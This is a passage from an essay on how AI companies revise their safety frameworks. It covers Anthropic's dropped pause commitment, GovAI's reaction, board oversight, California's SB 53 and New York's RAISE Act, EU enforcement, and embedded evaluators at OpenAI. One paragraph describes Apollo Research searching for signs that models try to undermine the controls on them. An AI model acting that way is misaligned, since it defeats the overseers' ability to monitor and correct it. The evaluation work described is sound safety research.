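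Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression but defends the change without regret, mainly because of what the old policy would have required. Its next safeguards were generally understood to include protecting models from theft by state-backed programmes. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing those safeguards within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have them by then without a pause that might last for years.

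Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone else. There may be a long period in which a developer can show neither that its model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped during such a period might look alarmist while its rivals caught up.

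If crossing a threshold forces a company to stop work, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. One argument is that this makes it harder for them to measure the model honestly. Karnofsky reports feeling this pressure, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

This effect is real, but it counts against every threshold that has consequences. The limit of 10 failures gives the chat model's team a motive to re-read the 14 failures and ignore the 486 refusals, but nobody would remove that motive by letting the team release the model regardless of the count. Another remedy is to keep the consequence and have someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's later conduct fits Karnofsky's argument, since the company declared that its AI research threshold had been met when doing so didn't require a pause.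 But Anthropic may also have had legal reasons to disclose the risk, so this one case can't settle whether the argument is right.

GovAI's first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative, mainly because of the change to the pause commitment. It thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, but a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would get less attention. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and GovAI worried that some would weaken theirs without adding anything in return. It also thought Anthropic could easily have made new promises, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

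GovAI became more favourable to the change after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which GovAI had always thought unlikely. It could also have kept the commitment and used the exception, but then it would have had a motive to argue that its own models added little to the risk. Instead, it openly dropped the commitment and added a public list of safety goals and risk reports that cover internal models. GovAI preferred this because it thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company won't keep. It also noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard already in place.

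GovAI's comparison is persuasive about which policy was best from then on, but less helpful for judging what Anthropic owed the people who had relied on the old one. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. He wanted to make it before the last possible moment, partly because a late retreat would send a worse signal. Some people gave private feedback on drafts. A public draft would have taken little effort compared with a year of internal work, and it would have given critics a chance to object, which Greenblatt thinks is the purpose of policies.

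Karnofsky wants people to judge such changes on their merits, without a strong presumption against loosening. That is a fair way to judge how the new policy affects safety, but it leaves out the promise, because even a good change can let down people who planned around the old rule.

### Boards and internal officers

In practice, the companies themselves approve these changes. At Anthropic, the board decides after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance. The trust cannot block a change to the policy, but it can block some risk reports. According to GovAI, both the board and the trust must approve a report if Anthropic decides to proceed partly because its models add little to the risk that other developers already create.

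Several senior officers at OpenAI and its internal Safety Advisory Group may propose changes to the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new laws. The legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, but the procedure doesn't require either body to vote on them.

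Directors can hold managers to account, but they usually know the results and share the company's interest in a release. They are less able to vouch for a change than the independent committees that monitor clinical trials, and they can't consent on behalf of customers or the public.

### What the law requires

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

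The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the final text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, copies this duty almost word for word. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original act, signed in December 2025, required annual independent audits and banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments signed in March 2026 removed both provisions.

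| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| After a material change | Publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can the regulator add requirements? | No similar power | Yes, including on publication |

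EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced the unit on 17 November and that developers must register by 1 January. Congress could still override both states' laws, as the White House has urged.

Neither law makes anyone outside the company approve a change, and the 30-day period comes after the change, which doesn't serve Greenblatt's purposes. A developer could loosen a threshold, release a model a week later, and publish its reasons three weeks after that. SB 53 doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also points out that SB 53 doesn't define a material modification. A reinterpretation like OpenAI's in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute might not count as one, since the text stays the same.

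A company can also keep its compliance document separate from its better-known policy. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one that California's SB 53 requires, and continues to run its older Preparedness Framework alongside it. GovAI notes that Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. If SB 53 applies only to the compliance document, a company could weaken its better-known policy without having to justify the change. A court might decide that the law covers both, because it defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

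The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the California law covers. Only the state's attorney general can seek it, so the school in the example couldn't use that provision to enforce the promise it relied on.

In the European Union, companies may voluntarily sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Under the code's *Safety and Security Chapter*, signatories commit to updating their frameworks (Measure 1.3) and notifying the European Commission's AI Office of them (Measure 1.4). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the rules by demanding information, demanding access to a model or recalling one. The Commission could back an objection to a weakened threshold with these powers, which California's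 regulator can't, but it would still be reacting to a decision the company had made.

### What can outside evaluators do?

Evaluators such as METR can get information that regulators and the public can't see. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose.

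In November 2026, OpenAI began a closer arrangement in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Apollo can access only agreed areas, but it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

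In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the resulting pilot program falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge. Since the pilot can only add to the evidence about OpenAI's models, the complaint is that OpenAI did less than it promised.

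None of this gives evaluators the power to approve thresholds. They can report that a model has crossed one, but the company can still move it. Evaluators could provide an independent statement of what the company had seen when it made a change and whether its models would have passed under the old wording, which Anthropic's changelog usually lacks. That would answer most of the questions about evidence, even if the underlying results stayed secret.

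Giving evaluators a veto would be harder to justify. Karnofsky points out that a company has little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer, because it can't discuss the confidential details in public. Many evaluators also have a conflict of interest, since Anthropic's employees have social ties to them and could become major donors.

### Should tightening be easier than loosening?

SB 53, the RAISE Act and OpenAI's procedure all treat a material change the same way whether it loosens or tightens a threshold. There is an obvious case for being stricter about loosening, because only loosening can turn a blocked result into a pass, and it is usually the change that the company profits from. A developer that discovers a new danger also shouldn't have to wait 30 days for comments before tightening a threshold in response.

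The main objection is that making rules harder to loosen than to tighten will discourage companies from tightening them at all. Karnofsky says the original policy would have been far less ambitious if its designers had expected people to treat later loosening as dishonourable. The chat model's team might try a 1% limit for a few months if it could easily go back to 2%, but not if going back would take a year of negotiation.

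Tightening a threshold can also do harm, by delaying a model promised to customers or taking staff away from more useful work. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on preventing the theft of its models displaced duller security work that would have protected against more threats.

It can also be hard to tell whether a change tightens or loosens a threshold. Anthropic's May 2026 rewording of its threshold for novel weapons lowered the level of harm that counted, which made it stricter, but also narrowed the kind of help that counted, which made it looser. If tightening needed less approval, companies would have a reason to combine a loosening with other changes and describe the whole revision as stricter.

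These objections mostly count against making loosening very difficult, so a company could still make it slower than tightening. It could tighten a threshold at once, publishing its reasons as it would for any other change, but wait for public comments before loosening one. It could give an experimental tightening an end date from the start, so that letting it lapse would not break a promise. If a change tightens some parts and loosens others, the company could put the stricter parts into force immediately and delay the rest. If nobody can separate the parts, the whole change should wait.
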